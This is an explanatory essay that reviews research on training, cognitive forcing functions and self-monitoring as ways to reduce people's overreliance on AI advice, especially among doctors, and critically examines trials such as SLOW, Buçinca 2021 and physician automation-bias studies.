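*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of the mnemonic SLOW, in which nearly all participants were qualified doctors. S stands for "Sure?", L for "look, lacking, link" (prompts to go back over the information), O for considering the opposite, and W for the worst-case scenario. Participants solved ten short cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias. After each case, the SLOW group had to complete an on-screen checklist before they could continue, so they didn't have to remember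 the mnemonic themselves.

The SLOW checklist made no measurable difference to accuracy. The SLOW group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more. The checklist didn't clearly slow people down either. The SLOW group took 1,472 seconds and the control group 1,359, a difference that could be chance, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through the checklist. The trial is weak evidence in either direction, because about three quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, and the number left for analysis appears as 74, 76 and 78 in different places in the paper.

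The pair also interviewed 20 doctors and students who thought aloud while they solved the cases, most of them using SLOW. Those who used the tool liked it and felt it made them more accurate and thoughtful. Some went back to the beginning and reframed the problem, and their treatment plans became safer even when the diagnosis stayed wrong. Thinking aloud may also have helped, since putting a thought into words slows it down. An evaluator who relied only on interviews would probably have recommended SLOW to hospitals.

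Other tests had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and debiasing in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. They then made fewer errors than the control group on written cases. *10 tips for clinical educators* cites a study by Chew and colleagues in which final-year medical students who had learned about biases outperformed a control group on five cases with common biases built in. Jenkins's course covered a single diagnosis, which may have made its rules easier to apply, but one trial isn't enough to tell.

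### What an effect of 0.26 means

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest estimate of the effect of debiasing training. It covers 54 randomised trials in educational settings, with 10,941 participants, and pools results from 41 of them. The trained groups showed less bias than the controls, with an average effect of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

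Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in units of the ordinary spread between people:

g = (trained mean − control mean) / standard deviation within the groups

with a small correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.26 puts the average trained person ahead of about 60% of untrained people, where a useless course would put her ahead of 50%. If a trap catches 50 untrained people in 100, it would catch about 40 trained ones. That is worth having for an hour's teaching, but it leaves most of the problem in place.

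An effect of this size is also hard to detect in a single study, which would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. A study with 145 trained and 46 control students can reliably detect only effects of about 0.47 or more, and one with 37 people in each group only effects of about 0.65 or more. In O'Sullivan and Schofield's trial, a g of 0.26 would have meant about 0.4 of an extra correct case, which is within their confidence interval. A small benefit could therefore explain both the null results and the meta-analysis.

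The true benefit may be smaller than 0.26, because Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias and found some sign that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Training barely helped against some biases, such as the representativeness heuristic. The most important limitation for lasting calibration is that the trials mainly tested people on the kind of task the course had targeted, and it is uncertain whether the training produces deeper learning or carries over to decisions outside the classroom.

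Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave the Carter Racing session to 71 national risk analysts, more than half of all those in one European country, and 118 master's students. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups, both on questions about national risks and on everyday ones. But everyone took the training, so some of the fall may have come from answering the same kind of question a second time. After the training, the analysts' answers still showed confirmation bias on more than a third of the items.

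### Courses about AI

None of these studies measured reliance on AI. The trial people are most likely to cite on that question is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

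Three assessors who didn't know each doctor's group scored the reasoning. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

The trial didn't test whether AI training protects doctors, because it had no untrained group. *Trust or Verify?*, its protocol, describes two groups, and the trial listing, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required every participant to have had at least ten hours of training with an LLM. Without the course, the doctors might still have lost 14 points, which would mean it made no difference, or they might have lost 30, which would mean it helped a lot. An earlier trial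 with 60 doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also enrolled only people with AI training.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that the drop is the ordinary effect of bad information. A doctor would also do worse with a mislabelled blood sample or a misprint in a textbook, and we wouldn't call that automation bias. To show that it matters whether the advice comes from an AI, a trial could present the same wrong diagnosis to some doctors as a colleague's opinion. It would also need a group with no advice. The control group in Pakistan had correct advice on every case, which presumably raised its scores. If the doctors given flawed advice would have scored 73% unaided, the advice did no net harm, and the gap between the groups reflects only the benefit of the correct advice they missed.

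The objection to the term "automation bias" is fair, but it matters less to a hospital, because a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient if the doctor would have believed a colleague as readily. The trial does show that wrong advice could still do considerable damage after 20 hours of training that included practice in critical evaluation.

A study of younger students has a similar gap in its design. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, most of all for those who started badly, and got worse for 26, or about one in seven. Since all the students heard the lecture, the study can't show whether more would have become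 less accurate without it.

The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy got worse gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students couldn't distinguish helpful from harmful influence. But a student who changed her ranking because of the chatbot and said so was right about having been influenced. Asking students whether the change was for the better would have been a more direct test.

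*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, a 2025 preprint by Puppart and Aru, provides the clearest negative result for a short lesson on AI literacy. A more hopeful 2026 study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of an LLM in a science task. Both results can hold, because a student may learn to ask better questions and decide more sensibly when to consult a chatbot, but still accept a wrong answer.

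### Why knowing about a pitfall often fails

A lecture can't carry out the third and fourth steps of Croskerry's method for a doctor, who has to notice the danger and treat it as a cue herself. Croskerry and colleagues give several reasons why these steps fail. Biases mostly work unconsciously, so she has no feeling of being biased to remind her of the rule. She also has to know which way the bias is pulling her and how strongly. Even then, she may be unable to give up her first conviction.

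She may also think the warning is meant for other people. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, and Heerma van Voss and colleagues explain that it arises because people look for their own biases by introspection. They can see their conclusion but not the associations that produced it, and the conclusion seems reasonable. In their study, both analysts and students rated themselves as less biased than the average person, and still did after the training, though by a little less. These ratings had almost no correlation with how much confirmation bias the same people showed on the test.

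AI adds a further difficulty, because a wrong answer from an LLM usually looks like the right ones and so gives the doctor no cue to be careful. In the hand injury, she at least has a visible cue, since she knows that she has just found a fracture. A warning about automation bias would apply to every output she reads that day, so it would soon stop working as a cue.

Strong emotion can help people remember a lesson. In an example from Croskerry and colleagues, a doctor dismisses a headache as harmless and the patient dies of bleeding around the brain. The doctor may then approach headaches differently for years. They suggest telling such stories in teaching sessions, because abstract talk about cognition is less vivid than a real disease. But a vivid story can also cause availability bias, and the doctor might start ordering scans for every headache. A course built on alarming AI failures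 carries the same risk.

### When a warning turns into general distrust

A general warning doesn't help people tell which outputs are wrong. At best it works like course B in the earlier example, and people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, instructions to stay sceptical made performance worse. Croskerry and colleagues had also listed "be more sceptical" as a possible debiasing strategy, again with no published examples.

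Discussing the limitations of AI may lower people's trust in it, whether or not they learn how an LLM works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the role of an LLM going through its training, while 133 did a control activity. The role-players rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, at 55.2 against 51.4. But trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the controls. The paper suggests that trust fell because both activities discussed the limitations of AI. Lower trust does not necessarily mean lower reliance, and it may have been an improvement for some people.

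A course can reduce this risk by teaching checks that can support either accepting or rejecting an output. For example, a doctor can learn to find out which dose and purpose an LLM assumed before she uses its treatment advice. This check would have exposed the mistake about the blood thinner, and it gives her a reason to accept the advice when the assumptions match the patient. A general warning to be careful with such advice gives her a reason to doubt all of it. Virginia Tech Carilion's *The Real Risk*, a blog post for medical teachers, recommends exercises in which students identify AI errors and explain why they are wrong. Such exercises should also include correct outputs, or students can succeed by objecting to everything.

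People can keep only a limited number of rules in mind. Croskerry has catalogued 32 biases that can affect a diagnosis, and O'Sullivan and Schofield count more than 40 strategies against bias in recent publications. A department would do better to pick three or four checks based on mistakes its own AI system has made, and to revise them whenever the system changes. Checking for errors the new version no longer makes wastes time and leads staff to think that checking is pointless.

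## Making people think before they accept an AI answer

A hospital can build a cognitive forcing function into its software to interrupt doctors, rather than rely on them to remember a rule. Buçinca and colleagues read the medical literature as showing that such interruptions improve diagnosis more than teaching does. But interruptions can also fail, as the SLOW checklist did, and they take time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right.

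### Six ways to interrupt

Suppose a hospital's software suggests diagnoses for chest pain. The most familiar way to make a doctor think before accepting a suggestion is to ask for her own diagnosis first. She then sees the software's and may change hers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) summarises two earlier tests of this procedure. Green and Chen (2019) found that it improved the joint performance of people and AI in a large study of ethical decision-making. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that it made people less likely to agree with the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong. The doctor still spends the full time of an unaided diagnosis, so the hospital loses much of the speed that may have persuaded it to buy the software.

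The software can also make the clinician wait. It shows her the patient's data for, say, 30 seconds before the suggestion appears, in the hope that she will form her own view and test the suggestion against it. A delay is easy to build, but she may spend it looking at her phone. The designer also has to decide how to explain the wait. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment read that the AI was processing the image, although the AI was simulated and no processing took place. That does no harm in a 15-minute study, but staff who discovered this at work would have good reason to distrust the vendor.

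An on-demand design hides the AI's suggestion until the user clicks a button, partly because people can cling harder to their first idea when unsolicited advice contradicts it. The design adds only one click, so few people will object, but a doctor who clicks at once hasn't thought about the case first. Chatbots already work on demand, and that didn't help the junior doctor in the chest-pain case, who asked before forming a view.

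A partial explanation leaves out some of the reasoning behind the software's suggestion, so the doctor has to supply it. It might list the findings that favour muscular pain and leave her to work out whether the ECG fits. This takes effort and medical knowledge. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested a stricter version, which gave people the explanatory information but withheld the AI's decision. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that such designs still explain only the option the AI selected. If the model suggests anxiety, the explanation covers anxiety but not the possibility of a heart attack.

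Some designs require a justification, such as one typed reason for accepting the suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, mention this type of forcing function but did not test it. They also credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that it helps to make people consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but Buçinca's experiment did not test that. The nearest evidence they cite comes from programming classes, where Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that learners stayed engaged when they had to explain their reasoning before receiving AI-written code. Typing a reason takes less time than making a full diagnosis, but a hurried doctor can just type "agree".

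When an AI system writes long documents or carries out tasks, the interruption can come at the planning stage. The system lists its proposed steps, and the person has to examine them before going on. A plan is shorter than the finished work, and mistakes are easier to fix before the work starts. However, the plan is also an AI output, and people may approve a plausible one without checking it carefully.

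### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these designs (answer first, wait and on demand) on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each picture of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then pick a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to swap and for what, and explained its choice with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient already low in carbohydrates instead of the main source. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this design added a confidence figure when the AI's confidence was low. Others had one of the forcing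 functions or no AI. Everyone completed two blocks of meals, each with a different design, and saw six wrong suggestions in total.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI on what to remove, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
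| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices, AI wrong | – | 30% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% on the choice of what to remove. Overreliance on the decision as a whole fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them.

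When the AI was wrong, people who had to stop and think found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who never saw a suggestion. Some people in the forcing group had chosen an ingredient before they saw the AI's answer, so presumably a fair number of them switched from a right choice to a wrong one.

Forcing also left overall accuracy where it was. If it helped with the wrong suggestions and the total didn't move, it probably did some damage on the right ones. Because three quarters of the suggestions were right, we can estimate H, the share of right suggestions that people went along with, from the table:

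H = (accuracy on all meals − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI was wrong) / 0.75

H is (0.56 − 0.02) / 0.75 = 0.72 for plain explanations and about 0.67 for forcing functions. If F is the overreliance rate (0.64 for plain explanations and 0.48 for forcing functions), d′ rises from about 0.2 to about 0.5 with forcing, and c moves from about −0.5 to −0.2. This suggests that forcing made people somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones and also more willing to reject suggestions in general. The estimate is rough because the inputs are rounded averages and the five-point fall in H is small enough to be noise.

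It still matters for anyone who plans to install a forcing function where the AI rarely errs. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and a 30-second wait has the effects just estimated. Staff would spend more than eight hours waiting, accept about three fewer wrong outputs and reject about 49 more right ones. If the hospital could identify a tenth of the cases that contained half of the errors, and imposed the wait only on those, staff would wait 50 minutes, accept one or two fewer wrong outputs and reject four or five more right ones.

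Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where a model predicts that they would substantially improve the decision. Somebody has to build that model first. If it also takes account of who is using the system, it has to judge each user's competence. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that such judgments take away some of a professional's control over their own development.

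### Who gains and who complains

In the 2021 experiment, participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also trusted the forcing functions a little less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but both of these gaps could be due to chance. They found the task equally difficult with either design. People often cite the experiment as finding that users dislike the designs that help them, which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

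The stronger evidence for a trade-off is correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and people who found the task hard did better at picking the right ingredient. This pattern could arise even if the design had no effect, because people who trust an AI tend to follow it whatever the interface looks like.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helps some people more than others. They used four questions to measure need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. Among participants above the median, forcing cut overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. They concluded that forcing functions mostly benefit people who already perform better, and so might widen the gap between the two groups.

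The evidence for that gap is weaker than it looks. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose by 21 percentage points in the group that enjoys thinking and by 17 in the other. The difference is larger for the whole decision, where correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. But the published comparisons test each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

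The two groups differed more clearly in their ratings. People who enjoy thinking trusted the forcing functions less than the plain explanations (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them less (3.44 against 3.75), while the other group rated both about the same. If this holds at work, most complaints about a forcing function will come from people it has helped, so a manager who judges it by complaints may underrate it.

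Expertise may matter as much as personality. De Jong suggests that withholding the AI's answer could help a novice learn to reason independently, while an expert who can evaluate the answer directly may find it tedious. The expert may also take it as doubt about her competence. De Jong asks whether the system, the organisation or the professionals themselves should decide which staff get the prompts.

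Many organisations buy AI to get through more work, but a forcing function deliberately slows that work down. De Jong argues that the extra time becomes hard to justify when a professional has to make many decisions a day to meet a target, and that organisations will feel pressure to switch if a competing tool offers the same AI without the forcing function.

An alternative to requiring people to check an AI's answer is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people to test the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. In one study they varied how hard the explanation was to use, and predicted that people would follow fewer wrong answers when it used highlighting instead of written text. They see overreliance partly as a sensible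 response to checks that take a lot of effort. On that view, a hospital might reduce overreliance more by putting the ECG trace next to the AI's claim about it than by adding a 30-second delay.

### Partial explanations and hard cases

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations in two experiments with 264 and 210 participants. The design is attractive because it doesn't need to lock the screen. People see the suggestion at once but can't take the explanation as a finished argument. Partial explanations were linked to lower overreliance, and the effect depended on need for cognition, as Buçinca and colleagues also found.

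They also found a limit that probably applies to most forcing functions. People engaged with the incomplete explanation when they felt able to reason the problem out themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. A design like this could therefore work well on cases a doctor would have handled anyway but fail on difficult ones, where a wrong suggestion is hardest to spot. Sherbino's students met the same obstacle when they searched for a second diagnosis and couldn't recognise it. Evaluators should report results for easy and hard cases separately, since an average could hide the failure on hard ones.

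### Reviewing a plan before it runs

Ghosh and colleagues applied the method to longer tasks. Their 214 online participants, all in the UK or the US, worked on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and cleaning up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, and so did the drafts based on them. The error was an unsound step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps.

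Participants rated how ready the output was, went through a forcing function, then rated the output again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked this feedback against the planted errors. One group had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and think about what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and the control group only clicked "Proceed".

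The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. But neither group differed reliably from the controls, which is the comparison that matters to a manager deciding whether to add a forcing function at all.

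The comparison may slightly understate the effect of the forcing functions. Participants in the control group also had to rate every output twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback, so they were probably more careful than ordinary users.

A further doubt is that Ghosh and colleagues also ran a regression that allowed for differences between people and tasks, and its results contradict the raw figures. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw figures, but in the regression its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the controls (odds ratio 0.45). People also did worse on faulty outputs than on sound ones in the raw figures, but better in the regression. Both contradictions would disappear if someone had coded the outcome backwards, counting inaccurate answers as accurate, but that is only a guess. Until somebody resolves the contradiction, the experiment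 is weak support for any particular prompt.

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. Participants rated the double exercise as more helpful than either exercise alone, but it did not reliably reduce overreliance. This is another reason not to choose a design based on how helpful people say it is.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how plan prompts might work when they do. Seven of the 12 opened the source document only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. Both exercises often led people to return to that document, including some who had barely looked at it. Verification scores measure this behaviour, and it would have been useful to have them for all 214 participants. One interviewee complained that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process", which is what a forcing function is meant to do.

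### A nudge that tells doctors where to look

The physician trial most directly relevant to LLMs combined an interruption with information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, reports on 72 physicians who assessed six written cases. According to the trial's listing, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, participants needed at least ten hours of structured training with LLMs. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 whenever they liked, and three of the six contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

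This study shares half its design with the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, in which flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points. Here, both groups received the same flawed advice, and the treatment group also received a two-part nudge. A general cue showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a second cue, specific to each case, showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived this second cue by averaging the outputs of three LLMs from different model families.

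Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Nudged physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who weren't nudged (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If flawed advice lowered scores about as much in this trial as in the earlier one, the nudge prevented roughly half of the loss, but the confidence interval also includes benefits too small to matter.

This intervention is more than a forcing function, which only makes the doctor think with the information she already has. The traffic light also gives her new information about which recommendations to doubt. In Lee and See's terms, the benchmark figure addresses calibration in the narrow sense, and the light addresses resolution. Every nudged physician received both cues, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The average reasoning score also can't show whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice,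 accepted more right advice, or both.

The light is also an AI output, and a doctor can rely on it too much. Models from different companies learn from overlapping data and make some of the same mistakes. When all three models agree with a wrong recommendation, the light will be green and the doctor will have more reason to accept it. A hospital that wants to use such a signal should measure how often the light is green when the recommendation is wrong, and test whether its doctors do worse on those cases than they would without the light.

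### Is it only the pause?

In a 2022 blog post, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people make decisions with data, described her disappointment with forcing functions. When she reads studies of them, she first wonders whether interrupting people is really all it takes. If a pop-up fixes the problem, she reasons, then people weren't deliberating in the first place, and the problem starts to look trivial. She thinks this reaction is partly unfair, because misinformation and trust in predictive models are serious matters even when the remedy is dull. But she suspects that the harder cases are those in which people do deliberate and are misled by the beliefs they start from.

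A commenter on her post replied that interrupting people is harder than it sounds, because people don't interrupt themselves. The commenter recalled driving 45 minutes to work and realising on arrival that they had paid no attention to any of the drive.

Another comment, apparently written by Hullman, contains a more useful idea. Researchers can use the effect of a simple forcing function as a baseline for more elaborate methods, because it estimates how much paying attention achieves by itself. The effect is then interesting when it changes how we interpret other results. For example, if a new kind of explanation reduces overreliance by 15 points but a blank 30-second pause reduces it by 14, the explanation has contributed almost nothing.

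Few of the experiments here allow that comparison. The three forcing designs in the 2021 experiment asked people to do quite different things, but their results were too close to tell apart. We would expect this if the designs helped mainly by making people pay attention, but also in any study with only six wrong suggestions per person. The plan experiment suggests that attention is not the main explanation, because the what-if exercise interrupted people as much as the assumptions exercise did, yet they accepted more faulty outputs. The physician trial had no third group that got a pause or a plain "please check this" message instead of the traffic light, so some unknown part of the 7.6 points may have come from something on the screen making the physicians look again.

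The same baseline would be useful for judging training. If a day's course achieves no more than a pop-up, the pop-up is the better choice because it costs less, at least for as long as it keeps working.

### When the prompt goes away

Buçinca and colleagues measured reliance while the forcing function was on, in sessions averaging 15 minutes. Ghosh and colleagues did the same over about an hour. Neither group tested people later without the function, so their results don't show whether it trained anyone.

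The 2021 data could offer limited evidence on whether the habit lasts once the forcing function is removed. Each participant used two designs in succession, so some must have gone from a forcing function to plain explanations. If they then relied less on wrong suggestions than people who had started with plain explanations, the habit would have lasted, if only for a few minutes. The published analysis doesn't report that comparison.

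Gajos and Mamykina studied what people learn from AI help. In their experiments on food choices, people who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better choices but didn't learn anything about nutrition, even when they answered before seeing the recommendation. People did learn when they got only the explanation and had to make the decision themselves. This is a reason to doubt that a design that improves decisions also teaches. It suggests that, to learn, people have to use the AI's information to reach an answer rather than to check an existing one.

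However, they learned about nutrition. Knowing more about carbohydrates helps a person catch an AI's mistakes about them, and better subject knowledge is probably an underrated way to calibrate trust. But it is not the same as a habit of checking, and knowing about nutrition wouldn't help someone judge an AI that summarises contracts. In the experiments, none of these forcing functions told people afterwards whether they had relied on the AI wisely. Training in self-monitoring adds that feedback.

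De Jong raises two worries about using prompts for months. The first is habituation. People who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to dismiss it without thinking, as they do with computer security warnings. The second is replacement. A professional who reflects on AI output only when prompted may never develop the habit of doing so on her own, or may lose it. Removing the tool would then leave her worse off than if she had never had it.

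Neither worry is a finding about AI prompts. De Jong leaves the question of replacement open and argues for habituation by analogy with research on warnings. The analogy is good and suggests a possible remedy, since the research he cites found that people habituate less to warnings that change their appearance. Replacement is more speculative, because a prompt could just as well build the habit, as when a learner driver starts checking the mirrors without being reminded.

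An organisation could test how the prompt affects staff over time by leaving it off in a random share of cases and tracking the share of wrong outputs they accept with and without it. It would have to look at both rates, not just the gap between them. Suppose staff accept 50% of wrong outputs with the prompt and 65% without it in the first month, and the gap has closed six months later. If both rates are now 50%, staff have acquired the habit of checking and the prompt can be removed. If both are 65%, they have stopped noticing the prompt. If the prompt has instead replaced their own checking, the unprompted rate would climb above 65% while the prompted rate stayed at 50%. The organisation could easily mistake this widening gap for success, because the prompt would seem to help more every month.

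## Training people to monitor their own reliance

Self-monitoring training shows people how well they have relied on AI so far. It is meant to let them decide for themselves when to stop and think, whereas with a forcing function the designer decides.

Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring and control. Monitoring is assessing one's own thinking, as when a reader notices that she hasn't taken in a paragraph. Control is acting on that assessment, for example by rereading the paragraph. Either can fail on its own. A doctor may know that she only skimmed an AI summary and sign it anyway because the clinic is running late. Or she may have plenty of time to look again but not do so because she feels no doubt.

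People using AI have to monitor three things: their own competence at the task, the AI's competence on the case at hand, and how well they have checked its output. Control is what they do next, such as accepting the output, opening the source or doing the work themselves. Forshaw, in *The Metacognition Paradox*, calls this "double metacognition", because people must track the AI's reasoning as well as their own.

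Courses about AI mostly cover how competent the AI is, but people's views of their own ability may matter as much. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig et al., 2023) cites a chess study in which players' confidence in themselves, but not their confidence in the AI, predicted how much they relied on it. It also cites a logical reasoning study in which the weakest performers overrated themselves and so relied on the AI too little.

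Tankelevitch and colleagues compare using generative AI to managing a team. Users have to know what they want, put it into words, judge work they didn't do, and decide which tasks to delegate. They also have to learn from failures, which is hard because a poor answer can have several causes. The prompt may have been vague, the model may be bad at that kind of task, or the same prompt might have produced a better answer on a second try. Users who catch an error but mistake its cause can draw the wrong conclusion about when to trust the system.

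### Why a fluent answer feels like a checked one

People seldom work out how likely they are to be wrong. They go by feelings, including how easily they take something in, which psychologists call processing fluency. This is a reasonable cue with human writing, since a muddled paragraph often reflects muddled thinking. An LLM's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so fluency is a much weaker cue there, but readers still respond to it.

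Most of the evidence Tankelevitch and colleagues collect on this point comes from research on other tasks. In one experiment, people judged answers to be more correct when the answers appeared sooner after the question. In another, faster online searches made people more confident that they would remember what they had found, though speed did not appear to affect their memory. Such confidence leads people to think for less time and change their minds less often. Long outputs may add to the problem. As people spend longer on a reasoning problem, they settle for answers they are less sure of, even when they can say they don't know.

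Newer studies have looked for the same effects with generative AI. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited AI-written abstracts were more confident in their edits than people who edited human-written ones. Most of that difference disappeared after controlling for how readable they found the text. When they weren't told where the abstracts came from, both kinds were about equally likely to be accepted after editing, so the extra confidence did not reflect a detectably better result.

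In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) tested whether people notice what an AI has left out. Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could draw on plans written by GPT-4. The researchers had removed one key step from each AI plan. They told everyone that such systems make mistakes and offered a bonus for the most complete plan. In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the AI's advice. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive it or not.

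Receiving advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. Some of that confidence may have been justified, because people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans. But those who chose the advice or relied on it also tended to miss key information. The random assignment supports the claim that advice raises confidence, but it gives weaker support to the claim that relying on advice makes people miss things, since people who rely heavily on an AI may be less careful planners anyway.

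Forshaw describes a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on reasoning tasks by three points, but they overestimated their performance by four. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, but it gives trainers a reason to measure whether a course on AI has improved people's judgment of their own performance or only raised their confidence.

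### Predict, then compare

If people's sense that they have checked an output is unreliable, they need something to compare it with. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) propose a way to provide this in medical training on AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for a doctor to review. They looked at the public materials of 25 US medical schools and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes.

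Their framework has four parts. Trainees learn to find errors in a note, to judge whether it reflects the reasoning of the consultation as well as the facts, to keep writing notes without AI, and to calibrate their trust. For the last part, trainees rate how accurate their review was and then compare the rating with the share of errors they actually found. The framework leaves some details open, but a working version could run like this:

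1. The trainer stages a consultation, has an AI scribe draft the note, and plants errors in it, such as a wrong dose, an invented finding or a missing allergy. Early notes contain one obvious type of error, and later ones contain subtler mixtures.
2. The trainee reviews and corrects the note without knowing how many errors it contains.
3. Before she sees any results, she writes down what share of the errors she thinks she caught.
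4. The trainer shows her every planted error, and she compares her prediction with the true figure, both overall and for each type of error.
5. She changes one thing about how she checks, then repeats the exercise on new notes with new errors.

Suppose a set of draft notes contains 100 statements, ten of them wrong. The trainee predicts she has caught 90% of the errors, but she has caught only five, or 50%, so her prediction was 40 percentage points too high. The breakdown by type of error is more useful than the total. She found all four wrong numbers but only one of the six statements attributed to the wrong person, such as one that recorded the mother's illness as the patient's own. Next time she will check who made each statement and whom it is about.

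In the second round, her prediction could become perfectly accurate in three quite different ways.

| | Predicted share caught | Wrong statements caught (of 10) | Right statements flagged as wrong (of 90) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 90% | 5 | 4 | 1.70 |
| Second round, more modest | 50% | 5 | 4 | 1.70 |
| Second round, more suspicious | 80% | 8 | 30 | 1.27 |
| Second round, better at checking | 80% | 8 | 5 | 2.43 |

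In the modest outcome, she has learned to predict a lower score but misses as many errors as before. That has some value if it leads her to ask a colleague to look at the note. In the suspicious outcome, as with course B in the earlier example, she catches more errors but also flags a third of the right statements. She has become better at telling right statements from wrong ones only in the last outcome. A trainer who tracked only the gap between prediction and result would consider all three equally successful. Omissions, which Raka and colleagues report are the most common error in AI-written notes, need a separate count.

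One prediction for a whole set also can't show whether she knows which notes she checked badly. For that, she can rate her confidence in her verdict on each note. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, use a standard measure called expected calibration error, which groups judgments by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of judgments in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

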